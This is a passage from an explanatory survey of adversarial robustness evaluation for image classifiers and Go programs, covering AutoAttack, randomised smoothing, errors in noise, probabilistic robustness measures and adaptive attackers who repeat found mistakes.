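One explanation for the early failures was that developers had tested their defences only with existing attacks. In an adaptive attack, the tester studies how a particular defence works and designs an attack against it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that nearly all new papers now included such a test. They attacked 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested this way. Their attacks substantially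 lowered the accuracy of every defence, in most cases to that of a baseline model without it.

Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for all defences. But they reported on every one of them, and the developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked. The new attacks used known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack designed for an earlier defence. A claim to have used an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attack suits the defence.

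### What AutoAttack standardised

Before AutoAttack, each developer chose the attacks, step sizes and number of repetitions for testing their own defence. Croce and Hein replaced these choices with a fixed set of four attacks:

- A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the usual loss.
- The same version of PGD with the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes.
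- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It sees the model's scores but does not use the slope.

The self-adjusting PGD starts with steps twice the size of the perturbation budget. At set points in the search, if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far. It therefore searches widely at first and then more closely around promising images.

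AutoAttack runs the attacks in order, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to defeat. It uses several because any one attack can fail badly. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD left 89.48% accuracy with the usual loss but 0.00% with the DLR loss. On another network, aiming the DLR attack at particular classes lowered the accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

This made published scores easier to compare, but the result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. AutoAttack gives its slope-based attacks 100 steps per run and Square Attack 5,000 queries, but a real attacker may use more. The k-winners-take-all network scored 18.50% under AutoAttack. Square Attack had lowered its accuracy by over 10 points more than the slope-based attacks had, a clear sign of masking. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

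RobustBench generally excludes models with zero gradients, models that use randomness and models that solve an optimisation problem for each image, because no standard test is reliable for all of them. A high AutoAttack score is therefore less reliable for such a model than for an ordinary adversarially trained network.

Developers can also tune their defences to a fixed test. RobustBench therefore flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable and invites adaptive attacks on them. Such checks still matter near the top of the leaderboard, as MeanSparse's lowered score showed. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences they studied. Croce and Hein likewise present AutoAttack as a minimum test. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a cycle in which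 developers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them.

### The average attack and the worst attack

A tester who runs many attacks can combine the results in different ways, and this choice can matter more than which attacks were run. The average accuracy over all attacks measures performance against an attacker who picks one at random. The lowest accuracy under any single attack measures performance against an attacker who must use the same method on every image. To measure robust accuracy, the tester needs the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack.

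Xia and colleagues show how far apart these figures can be. They made 660 attacked versions of each CIFAR-10 test image by combining six sets of permitted changes, 22 losses and five ways of preparing the attack. The table gives results for their five adversarially trained networks. The fourth column covers only the 110 versions within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.024, or about 6 steps.

| Training method | Average over 660 versions | Strongest single attack | Images that survive all ℓ∞ versions | Images that survive all 660 |
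|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 69.2% | 25.5% | 56.5% | 0.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 71.6% | 19.7% | 56.4% | 0.9% |
| Bilateral | 69.2% | 28.5% | 55.8% | 0.4% |
| Instance-adaptive | 72.1% | 22.8% | 57.8% | 0.6% |
| Customised | 72.4% | 30.7% | 56.4% | 0.3% |

On average, the networks seem to keep about 70% accuracy, as in the running example, but they classify almost no image correctly in all 660 versions. The customised network ranks first on average accuracy and on accuracy under the strongest single attack, but last on the share of images it classifies correctly in every version.

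The fall from 70% to below 1% reflects more than a correction for weak attacks, because the six sets of changes amount to six different threat models. Three limit changes to pixel values under the ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, and three limit how far pixels can move within the picture. Under ℓ∞ attacks alone, the tested networks still classify more than half of the images correctly. Adding the ℓ1 attacks causes nearly all the rest of the fall, so the networks' resistance to ℓ∞ changes did not carry over to ℓ1 changes. The ℓ1 budget of 30.5 is about two and a half times the one in the tests by Scionis and colleagues. Xia and colleagues set each budget at the point where an undefended network's accuracy fell below 1%.

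The choice of attacks also inflates the average. Four of the five ways of preparing an attack are transfer attacks, made against a different network, so 528 of the 660 versions were made without the target network's own gradient. The 22 losses also appear to include the correct class among the ten possible targets. If so, for every image, one loss would push the image towards the correct class and another would be constant, which gives the attack no direction. These two losses account for 60 versions and could have raised the average by about three percentage points at most.

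Even so, the study gives a good reason to combine attacks image by image. For the network trained by Madry's method, no single ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attack lowered accuracy below 41.9%, but only 3.5% of images were classified correctly under all 220 of these attacks, because different attacks succeeded on different images. Averaging accuracy across attacks would hide this, and a tester could raise the average by adding weak attacks.

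### Certification by adding noise

Certification avoids the search for harmful changes altogether. Exact methods determine whether one exists, but in 2019 they had not been shown to work beyond moderate-sized networks. Conservative methods handle larger networks but sometimes fail to certify an image that is in fact safe. Randomised smoothing is a conservative method that works with any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set it out as follows:

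1. Take a classifier f that works well on noisy images.
2. Make many copies of the image x, and add to each pixel value a random draw from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Let f classify every copy. The smoothed classifier g gives the most common answer.
4. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p_A on the probability of that answer and an upper bound p_B on the probability of any other.
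5. Calculate the certified radius R.

The formula is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. No change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter g's answer. If σ is 0.25, p_A is 99% and p_B is 1%, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.125 × 4.66, or about 0.58. If g's answer is correct, the image counts towards certified accuracy at any ℓ2 budget below 0.58, including the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

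The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier would lose most from the move, given that it chose the top class with probability p_A beforehand. With two classes, it is one whose decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the change. For that classifier, a change δ lowers the probability of the top class to

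Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where Φ gives the share of the bell curve to the left of a point. In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers the probability from 99% to Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%. The top class still has a majority, and it loses that majority only at a length of 0.58. Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from p_A and p_B alone, although a particular classifier may withstand larger changes.

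Nobody can calculate the exact probabilities for a neural network, so the certificate holds only at a stated level of confidence. Suppose f gives the same answer for all 1,000 of 1,000 noisy copies. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62 when σ = 0.25. With 100,000 identical answers, the radius would increase only to 0.95. The proof also applies only to g, which needs many runs of f to classify each image.

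More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet in 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, and clean accuracy fell to 44%.

These radii are small compared with the changes allowed on the ℓ∞ leaderboards. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could shift all of them by only a third of a step, while the leaderboard budget allows four steps. To cover every change allowed in the standard CIFAR-10 test, R would have to exceed 1.74. With σ = 0.25, f would have to give the same answer on all but about two in a trillion noisy copies. With σ = 1, the same answer on 96% of copies would be enough, but the noise would have a standard deviation equal to the whole range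 from black to white.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that in 2026 the radii certified by smoothing are still typically too small to cover even imperceptible changes, and that the method needs a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues leave certified accuracy off RobustBench because it often greatly understates robustness. The leaderboard therefore gives an upper bound on each model's robust accuracy but no lower bound.

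## The worst change compared with a random change

The distances that randomised smoothing certifies are small because a classifier can label almost every noisy copy of an image correctly and still misclassify a changed copy very close to the original. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained classifiers, gives an extreme example from CIFAR-10. When every pixel value in the images that an undefended network classified correctly was changed by a random amount of up to 0.03, just under 8 steps, the network still gave the right answer 97.64% of the time, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0%.

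The random test measures a different quantity from robust error:

random error = E( probability, for a random δ, that f(x + δ) ≠ y )

Robust error counts an image as wrong if any permitted change δ causes an error, while random error uses the probability that a randomly chosen δ does. If one in a billion permitted changes to an image causes an error, that image adds one billionth to the random error count and 1 to the robust error count.

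### Distance to a flat boundary

Suppose an image lies at distance d from a flat decision boundary, and the model is wrong everywhere beyond it. Add Gaussian noise to the image, with an independent draw of standard deviation σ for each of the 3,072 values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. Whichever way the boundary faces, that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the model errs when it exceeds d. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, then

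μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ again gives the share of the standard bell curve to the left of a point. The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula, but it does determine the length of the noise. A typical noise vector has an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × σ, or about 55σ.

| Error in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
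| 10% | 1.28σ | 43 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 18 |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 12 |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ | 9 |

A model that gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong also makes an error on a changed image 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy. An attacker can reach that error with a much smaller change because the attacker puts the whole change into one direction, while noise is spread over 3,072. Cutting the error rate on noisy copies from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. For the nearest error to be as far away as a typical noisy copy, that rate would have to fall to about one in 10^669.

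The gap can be even wider when the limit applies to each pixel value, as in the standard CIFAR-10 test. Suppose the model errs when the sum of all the shifts passes some threshold, with shifts in the harmful direction counted as positive. If each shift is chosen uniformly at random between −8 and 8 steps, the sum has a standard deviation of 256 steps. An attacker who moves every value 8 steps in the harmful direction reaches 24,576 steps, or 96 standard deviations. If one random change in a million causes an error, the threshold is at 4.75 standard deviations, or about 1,217 steps. The attacker can reach that threshold by moving 1,217 of the 3,072 values one step each.

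### The test on real networks

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so whether the formula describes them has to be tested. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that it does, at least roughly. Image classifiers make mistakes on noisy pictures. If the boundary were flat, the rate of those mistakes would imply errors about as close to the clean pictures as the ones attacks find. On this view, we don't need to assume that the boundary has strange properties.

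Ford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. For each dataset, one network had ordinary training and one was trained on images with Gaussian noise. The third CIFAR-10 network had adversarial training by Madry and colleagues. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. They then compared the formula's predicted distance to the nearest error, 2.33σ, with the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error that PGD could find.

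Most of the medians for groups of 50 images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from the line most, with errors farther away than predicted. Some of that departure could come from PGD missing the nearest error.

The flat boundary describes typical images fairly well, but it can be wrong by a large factor for a particular image. In one ImageNet example with σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim at any class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. For a CIFAR-10 image with 0.21% "frog" errors at σ = 0.04, the formula predicts a distance of 0.115, and the attack found a frog error at 0.159. Ford and colleagues give the prediction as 0.081,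 which would match an error rate of 2.1%.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the same expression without assuming a flat boundary, but it measures distance from the noisy copies of an image instead of from the clean image. If any model mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, where μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies are within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, because errors in any other pattern with the same μ are at least as close to a typical noisy copy.

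In its general form, the inequality gives a minimum for every distance r:

share of noisy copies within r of an error ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ )

If a model mislabels 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% are within 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. For only 30% to be within 0.5 of an error, the model could mislabel no more than about one noisy copy in 60 million. No training method can avoid this limit, because the theorem applies to any model.

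Ford and colleagues also measured how close the five networks come to the theorem's limit. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran PGD for 200 steps from each copy. The median distances to an error were already near the limit. A network this close to the limit can become much more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had reduced these errors, raising the average noise level at which the network reached 1% error.

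In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved a bound relating a classifier's error rate on a simple synthetic dataset to the average distance from a data point to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues' later version applies to real photographs, but only after Gaussian noise is added to them.

The link to noise also gives a simple check on defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues had already shown to rely on gradient masking, and found that none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Counting errors on noisy pictures requires no attack, so gradient masking cannot hide them. However, the check can miss real robustness. The adversarially trained MNIST network by Madry and colleagues resists small changes but does no better in noise, and Ford and colleagues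 treat it as a special case in which the boundary is not close to flat.

### What error in noise leaves unexplained

The theorem does not apply to clean images. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all noisy copies lie about 55σ from the original, so the original is not typical of them. A model could in principle have errors near most noisy copies and none near the original. For clean images, the argument relies on measurements that fit a flat boundary, and the MNIST network is an exception.

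The argument links errors under attack to errors in noise, but it doesn't explain why networks make errors in noise at all. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images, while an ordinary network labelled 95% of clean test images correctly. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between training and test images under attack.

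Human vision makes the puzzle harder, because people seem to cope with both noise and small changes. The inequality would also apply to a person who always gave the same answer to the same picture. Suppose that, for pictures with noise of σ = 0.1, the nearest picture the person would mislabel is typically at least 1.0 away. The person could then mislabel at most about one noisy picture in 10^23, a rate that no experiment could check. People may therefore mislabel pictures closer to ordinary ones than anyone has noticed, or their errors on noisy pictures may be extraordinarily rare.

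A formula based only on distance and error rate also leaves out what the errors look like and where they occur. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied an artificial visual task in which the true boundary between the classes was known. With practically unlimited training data, the network's ordinary errors lay close to that boundary, on pictures that were also hard for people. Adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere, often as obvious mistakes. When the attacker could use only pictures that the task could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the rest looked like ordinary mistakes on hard pictures. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. These results support the connection with noise, but suggest that many adversarial errors come from regions that ordinary data never reach.

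### Scores for one image with 0.1% harmful changes

Researchers have proposed several measures that fall between a model's performance on the average change and its performance on the worst one. To compare them, suppose a model labels a photograph correctly when it is unaltered, but 0.1% of the permitted changes cause an error. Each of those changes has a loss of 1, and the rest have a loss of 0.

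Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use the probability of an error itself. The tester states an input model, which is a probability distribution over the changes, and a function s that is zero or more whenever the network fails. For a classifier, s can be the highest score of any other class minus the score of the class chosen for the unaltered image. The measure is

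violation probability = P( s(x + δ) ≥ 0 ) for δ drawn from the input model

The imagined photograph has a violation probability of 0.001. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) extends the measure from one input to a whole network by averaging it over inputs.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set a tolerance ρ and ignore errors up to that share:

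ProbAcc(ρ) = share of inputs for which P( f(x + δ) = y ) ≥ 1 − ρ

Only 0.1% of the changes to the photograph cause an error, so it counts as correct with a tolerance of 1% and as an error with a tolerance of 0.01%. This kind of count has no slope for training to follow, so Robey and colleagues train on a tail average, the mean loss over the worst share ρ of changes. Among the worst 1% of changes to the photograph, one in ten causes an error, so the tail average is 0.1.

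Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, keep every change in the average but give more weight to those with a high loss:

q-norm = ( E( loss^q ) )^(1/q)

This measure equals the average loss at q = 1 and approaches the highest loss as q grows. The photograph scores 0.001^(1/q), which is about 0.50 at q = 10. A related measure, the tilted loss, is (1/t) × ln E( e^(t × loss) ), where t serves the same purpose as q.

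| Measure | Setting | Score of the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | none | 0.001 |
| Error beyond a tolerance | ρ = 1% | 0 |
| Error beyond a tolerance | ρ = 0.01% | 1 |
| Tail average | worst 1% | 0.1 |
| Tail average | worst 0.1% | 1 |
| q-norm | q = 10 | 0.50 |
| q-norm | q = 100 | 0.93 |
| Tilted loss | t = 10 | 0.31 |
| Worst change | none | 1 |

All of these scores describe the same model and the same photograph. The 0.1% error rate for random changes within 8 steps also doesn't determine how small a harmful change can be. If the model's answer depends equally on all 3,072 values, as in the earlier calculation, moving about 790 of them by one step is enough to cause an error. If it depends on a single pixel value, the attacker must move that value by 7.98 steps, which is nearly the whole budget.

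Averaging the violation probability over a test set loses information about how errors are spread across images. Suppose one model mislabels every image under 0.1% of changes, and another mislabels one image in a thousand under all changes and the rest under none. Both have an average accuracy of 99.9% under random changes, but their robust accuracies are 0% and 99.9%. With a tolerance of 1%, they score 100% and 99.9%, which ranks the first model higher even though an attacker could make it mislabel every image.

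A fixed tolerance also creates a sharp cutoff. At ρ = 1%, an image with 0.9% harmful changes counts the same as an image with none, and an image with 1.1% counts the same as one that the model always gets wrong. The q-norm has no such cutoff, but Robey and colleagues object that the value of q has no clear meaning for robustness. It is much less obvious what a user accepts by choosing q = 10 than by choosing ρ = 1%, which allows one failure in a hundred.

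### Finding rare errors

Rare errors are hard to measure by random sampling. If 1,000 random changes to an image cause no errors, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% of such changes cause errors. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million random changes to the same image, with no errors.

Webb and colleagues therefore break the rare event into a series of common ones:

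1. Draw a set of random changes and calculate s for each.
2. Keep the tenth that come closest to causing an error.
3. Copy these until the set is back to its original size, and move each copy by small random steps that never take it below the level just reached.
4. Repeat until s reaches zero, then multiply the shares kept in all the rounds.

If each of five rounds keeps a tenth of the changes and 40% of the last set cause errors, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million. The search would never end if there were no errors to find, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the running estimate falls below a chosen limit and report zero.

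Rice and colleagues face the same difficulty at high values of q, where a few bad changes dominate the average. At q = 1,000, on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 500 random draws per image gave a q-norm of 1.216, while a sampler that gradually moves towards changes with a high loss gave 4.991. The table shows that sampler's results, using the networks' usual smooth loss and changes of up to 0.03. Lower values are better.

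| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On random changes | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network is the worst of the three at q = 1 and the best from q = 100 upwards. It overtakes the standard network between q = 1 and q = 10. Even at q = 1,000, the standard network's score is just over a quarter of the loss that PGD finds, so weighting bad changes very heavily still gives a much lower value than searching for the worst one.

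### Training for most changes instead of all

The argument for a tolerance is that having to withstand a few rare changes causes most of the error that robustness adds. Robey and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes that follow bell curves in d dimensions, with changes limited in ℓ2 length. If a linear classifier has to withstand every change, its lowest possible error stays above the best clean error by an amount that does not vanish as d grows. If it may fail on a fixed share of changes, however small, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. They also construct learning problems that need far fewer training examples with a tolerance than without one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same case.

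In 3,072 dimensions, only 1% of random changes of length up to ε move an image more than 0.042ε towards a given flat boundary. A model can therefore withstand the other 99% by keeping its boundary about 0.042ε from the image. This distance is so small that the model gives up little clean accuracy, but an attacker who can move the image the full ε towards the boundary will cross it easily.

Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show that a network can withstand most random changes and still fail under attack. At a budget of 8/255, a network trained on the tail average had 93.82% clean accuracy and classified 88.55% of the test images correctly under at least 99% of random changes. A network with ordinary adversarial training scored 84.38% and 82.32% on the same two measures. Under a PGD attack, the tail-average network's accuracy was 0.71%, compared with 47.07% for the adversarially trained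 network.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting that adversarial training generally improves robustness to random changes more than methods designed for that purpose. But they count only images that the network classified correctly before the change, so a network is not penalised for low clean accuracy. Under Robey and colleagues' formula, an image misclassified before the change normally counts as a failure. The last column shows approximate scores for all images, calculated by multiplying the published figures by clean accuracy. All the networks are ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10.

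| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Withstand 99% of random changes, among images first classified correctly | The same, among all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| On the tail average | 89.91% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 84.8% |

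Adversarial training scores about three points higher than noise training in one column and seven points lower in the other. The two papers' results therefore agree better than their conclusions suggest. Adversarial training makes a network's correct answers very steady but gives it fewer of them. When the random changes are four times as large, at up to 0.12 per pixel value, the adversarially trained network scores higher on both measures and gets about 80% of all images right on average, compared with 66% for the noise-trained network and 45% for the standard one.

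AT-PR, a method from 2025, aims to improve accuracy under random changes but uses the search from adversarial training. For each training image, it runs PGD from several starting points to find changes that cause errors, then picks the one surrounded by the largest region in which every change also causes an error. Training on that change should remove the greatest share of harmful changes. Compared with a network from ordinary adversarial training, the resulting network is 2.5 points more accurate on clean images and 2.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Each pass through the training data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for adversarial training and 3 for standard training.

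Zhang, Wang and colleagues cautiously suggest, based on their comparison, that there may be little practical need for separate methods to resist random changes. That is reasonable for large changes or for users who also expect attacks. For users who expect only small random changes, plain noise training did better over all images and took a tenth of the training time.

### Natural variation, chance and a searching opponent

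If harmful changes arise by chance, the violation probability is the natural measure. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. The manufacturer cannot expect the network to be perfect, and proving it perfect would be impractical even if it were, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell. It can compare an estimate of how often the network fails with an acceptable risk, whereas knowing only that some harmful change exists helps little with the decision.

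Such an estimate is only as good as its assumptions about the inputs. In the tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the standard network kept 47.1% of its correct answers under uniform noise and 30.6% under Gaussian noise, both at the 0.12 setting. Neither kind of noise is much like bad weather, so a probability calculated for independent noise on each pixel is not the probability that a car's camera will fail in fog. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped a CIFAR-10 network in noise but lowered its accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on pictures with severely altered contrast. An ImageNet network trained on noise classified 57% of very noisy pictures correctly, but only 10% when the same pictures were saved as compressed files.

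A tolerance for each input suits an operator who needs the system to work reliably on every input, for example when a camera photographs the same part many times under slightly different lighting. A system could average 99.9% accuracy and still get one part wrong every time, and a tolerance for each input would count that part as a failure.

Worst-case measures can be useful even without an opponent. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) points out that users with a good worst-case guarantee don't need to know which inputs matter in their application. A developer who can't predict the conditions of use may prefer such a guarantee to a probability based on a guess. The drawback is that making a model withstand changes that might never occur lowers its clean accuracy.

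An opponent can search for a harmful change and use it every time, even if it would rarely occur by chance. A measure that leaves out rare changes therefore leaves out the ones the opponent is looking for. This weakens Robey and colleagues' argument that adversarial training overcompensates for rare events. Their network was steady under random changes but failed on almost every image under PGD. Low error under random changes therefore doesn't protect a model from such an opponent, but high error is a bad sign because, as Ford and colleagues argue, a model that still makes mistakes in ordinary noise cannot be secure against someone who looks for mistakes.

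The tail average, here the mean over the worst 1% of changes, equals the highest error an opponent could cause if they could make any change at most 100 times as likely as it would be by chance. For the imagined photograph, that opponent raises the error from 0.1% to 10%. This limit could describe someone who can influence the conditions without controlling them, but not an attacker who sets every pixel value.

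Many physical attacks combine choice with chance. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign chooses the design, but not the weather or the angle from which a car approaches. The matching measure takes the worst case over the attacker's choices and the average over everything else:

error = max over designs a of P( the model errs on the sign with design a, in random conditions )

If the best design fools the model in 60% of conditions, the error for that sign is 60%. The error might be near zero if it were averaged over random designs as well as conditions, and it might be 100% if it were measured in the worst weather with the best design.

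## Attackers who choose the input and try again

An attacker who can set every pixel value still leaves one thing to chance in the standard CIFAR-10 test, which is the image to alter. If the attacker can choose that too, the average over images in the formula for robust error becomes a maximum:

worst-case error = max over all images x and permitted changes δ of 1[f(x + δ) ≠ y]

This value is 1 if the model errs on any input the attacker may submit, and 0 otherwise. The model in the running example misclassifies 100 of the 10,000 unaltered test images. An attacker who may pick any test image and knows one of those 100 can succeed every time by submitting it unchanged. Some of the 100 may be images with wrong labels, but the attacker needs only one real mistake. A model with a robust error of 1% instead of 30% would fail just as reliably against this attacker.

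### One mistake, repeated

The attacker does not have to know in advance which images the classifier gets wrong. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes an attacker who submits ordinary test images one at a time until the classifier gets one wrong, then submits that image over and over. If the clean error rate is r, the search takes 1/r tries on average, or 50 tries against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2% clean error. An attacker with 10,000 tries therefore causes an average of 9,951 errors, an error rate of 99.51%.

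In the running example, the attacker needs 100 tries on average to find an image that the model gets wrong. Repeating that image for the rest of 10,000 tries gives an error rate of 99.01%. If the attacker also alters each image, 30% of images work, so the search takes about three tries and the error rate is 99.98%. The rise from 1% to 30% error therefore saves an attacker who can repeat a mistake freely about 97 tries.

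The difference matters much more when tries are limited. With ten tries, the attacker finds a mistake 9.6% of the time using unaltered images and 97% of the time using altered ones. Goodfellow suggests limiting queries per user, since many legitimate users need only a few. An attacker with many accounts could get around this limit.

Goodfellow estimates the error over m tries as (m − 1/r)/m, which is accurate when the search almost always ends early. By that formula, a classifier would need a clean error of roughly one in 10,000 to keep the error over 10,000 tries down to 5%. But the length of the search varies, and a short search leaves thousands of tries for repeating the mistake. Averaging over searches of every length gives

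error over m tries = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − (1 − r)^m) / (r × m)

With a clean error of one in 10,000, this comes to 37%. Keeping it to 5% would require a clean error of about one in 100,000. Goodfellow thought that on many tasks even the best possible classifier has an error well above one in 10,000. The correction therefore strengthens his conclusion that no deterministic classifier could be reasonably secure on those tasks.

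Adversarial training does not help against this attack, and it can make the attack easier by raising clean error. The best standard CIFAR-10 model has a clean error of 0.5%, so the attacker needs 200 tries on average to find a mistake among unaltered images. MeanSparse has a clean error of 6.4%, which reduces the average to 16 tries.

Randomizing the classifier's answers does not solve the problem either. If its most likely answer to an image is wrong, an attacker who keeps submitting that image will cause an error at least half the time, because the right answer can be no more likely than the wrong one. Letting the classifier decline doubtful images makes the attacker search longer, but the attack still works if the classifier still misclassifies any image it accepts.

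Goodfellow proposes a classifier that keeps changing while it is in use. His simplest example stores every input and declines to classify any it has seen before, which keeps the attacker's error rate at or below r. He presents this only as a demonstration. Two people might innocently submit the same email to a spam filter, an attacker could vary an image slightly, and an attacker with a copy of the model could collect 10,000 different misclassified inputs beforehand.

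Whether an attacker can keep trying inputs until one works depends on the application. Goodfellow considers someone who wears patterned glasses to get past a face-recognition camera at a guarded entrance. A person who keeps coming back in different glasses risks arrest, so the useful figure is the share of people who could get in with the right pair. If the attackers can buy the same system and test it at home, they can look for a suitable person first, and a low share only makes that person harder to find. A detector of faked images is more vulnerable because, even if it is 99% accurate, a forger can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts and spread the one that passes. That fake is then more credible than it would have been without a detector.

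### A contest with no permitted mistakes

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that scores classifiers on their worst-case error. Each classifier labels photographs as "bird" or "bicycle", or declines to answer. To qualify, it has to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly and may decline the rest. Attackers receive its code and weights and may submit any picture, with no required starting image and no perturbation budget. A single picture defeats the classifier if a panel of people all agree that it obviously shows a bird and the classifier answers "bicycle", or the reverse.

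The panel's judgment replaces the assumption that small changes never alter the true label. This allows a much wider range of attacks, but someone has to look at every picture, so the rules limited each team to ten submissions a day. The running example's model would probably fail this test quickly. It could pass only if it declined to answer whenever it would otherwise be wrong, including on mistakes nobody had found yet.

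Half of the prize money was for the first classifier to survive 90 days. Surviving would be evidence that skilled people had tried and failed, which is weaker than a proof. Brown and colleagues planned to open the main contest once classifiers could withstand three fixed attacks in a warm-up. Nobody appears to have published a result from the main contest, so we still don't know whether any classifier could meet its standard.

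### Go programs that lose to weaker play

Programs that play the board game Go are the clearest example of strong average but weak worst-case performance. An opponent's moves help decide which positions the program has to judge, and only the rules of the game limit those moves. Nobody has to check whether a label is still valid, because the final score determines who won.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested KataGo, a leading Go program, against adversaries, which are programs trained to beat it. KataGo's strength depends on its "visits", a measure of how much it searches before each move. The paper rates KataGo as comparable to a top-100 European player with no search, much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, and far beyond them at ten million. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested later versions of KataGo trained on positions from the earlier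 attack. The table combines results from both papers and covers several adversaries.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest network in the 2022 tests | no search | 99.9% |
| Same network, with a fix for the first weakness | no search | 100% |
| Same network, with the fix | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Same network, without the fix | 10 million | 72% |
| Defended network, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
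| Defended network, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |

More search helped, but the adversary still won most games even when the program searched enough to play far better than any human. Ordinary matches didn't reveal this weakness. The fixed version seemed about as strong as the unfixed one, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits.

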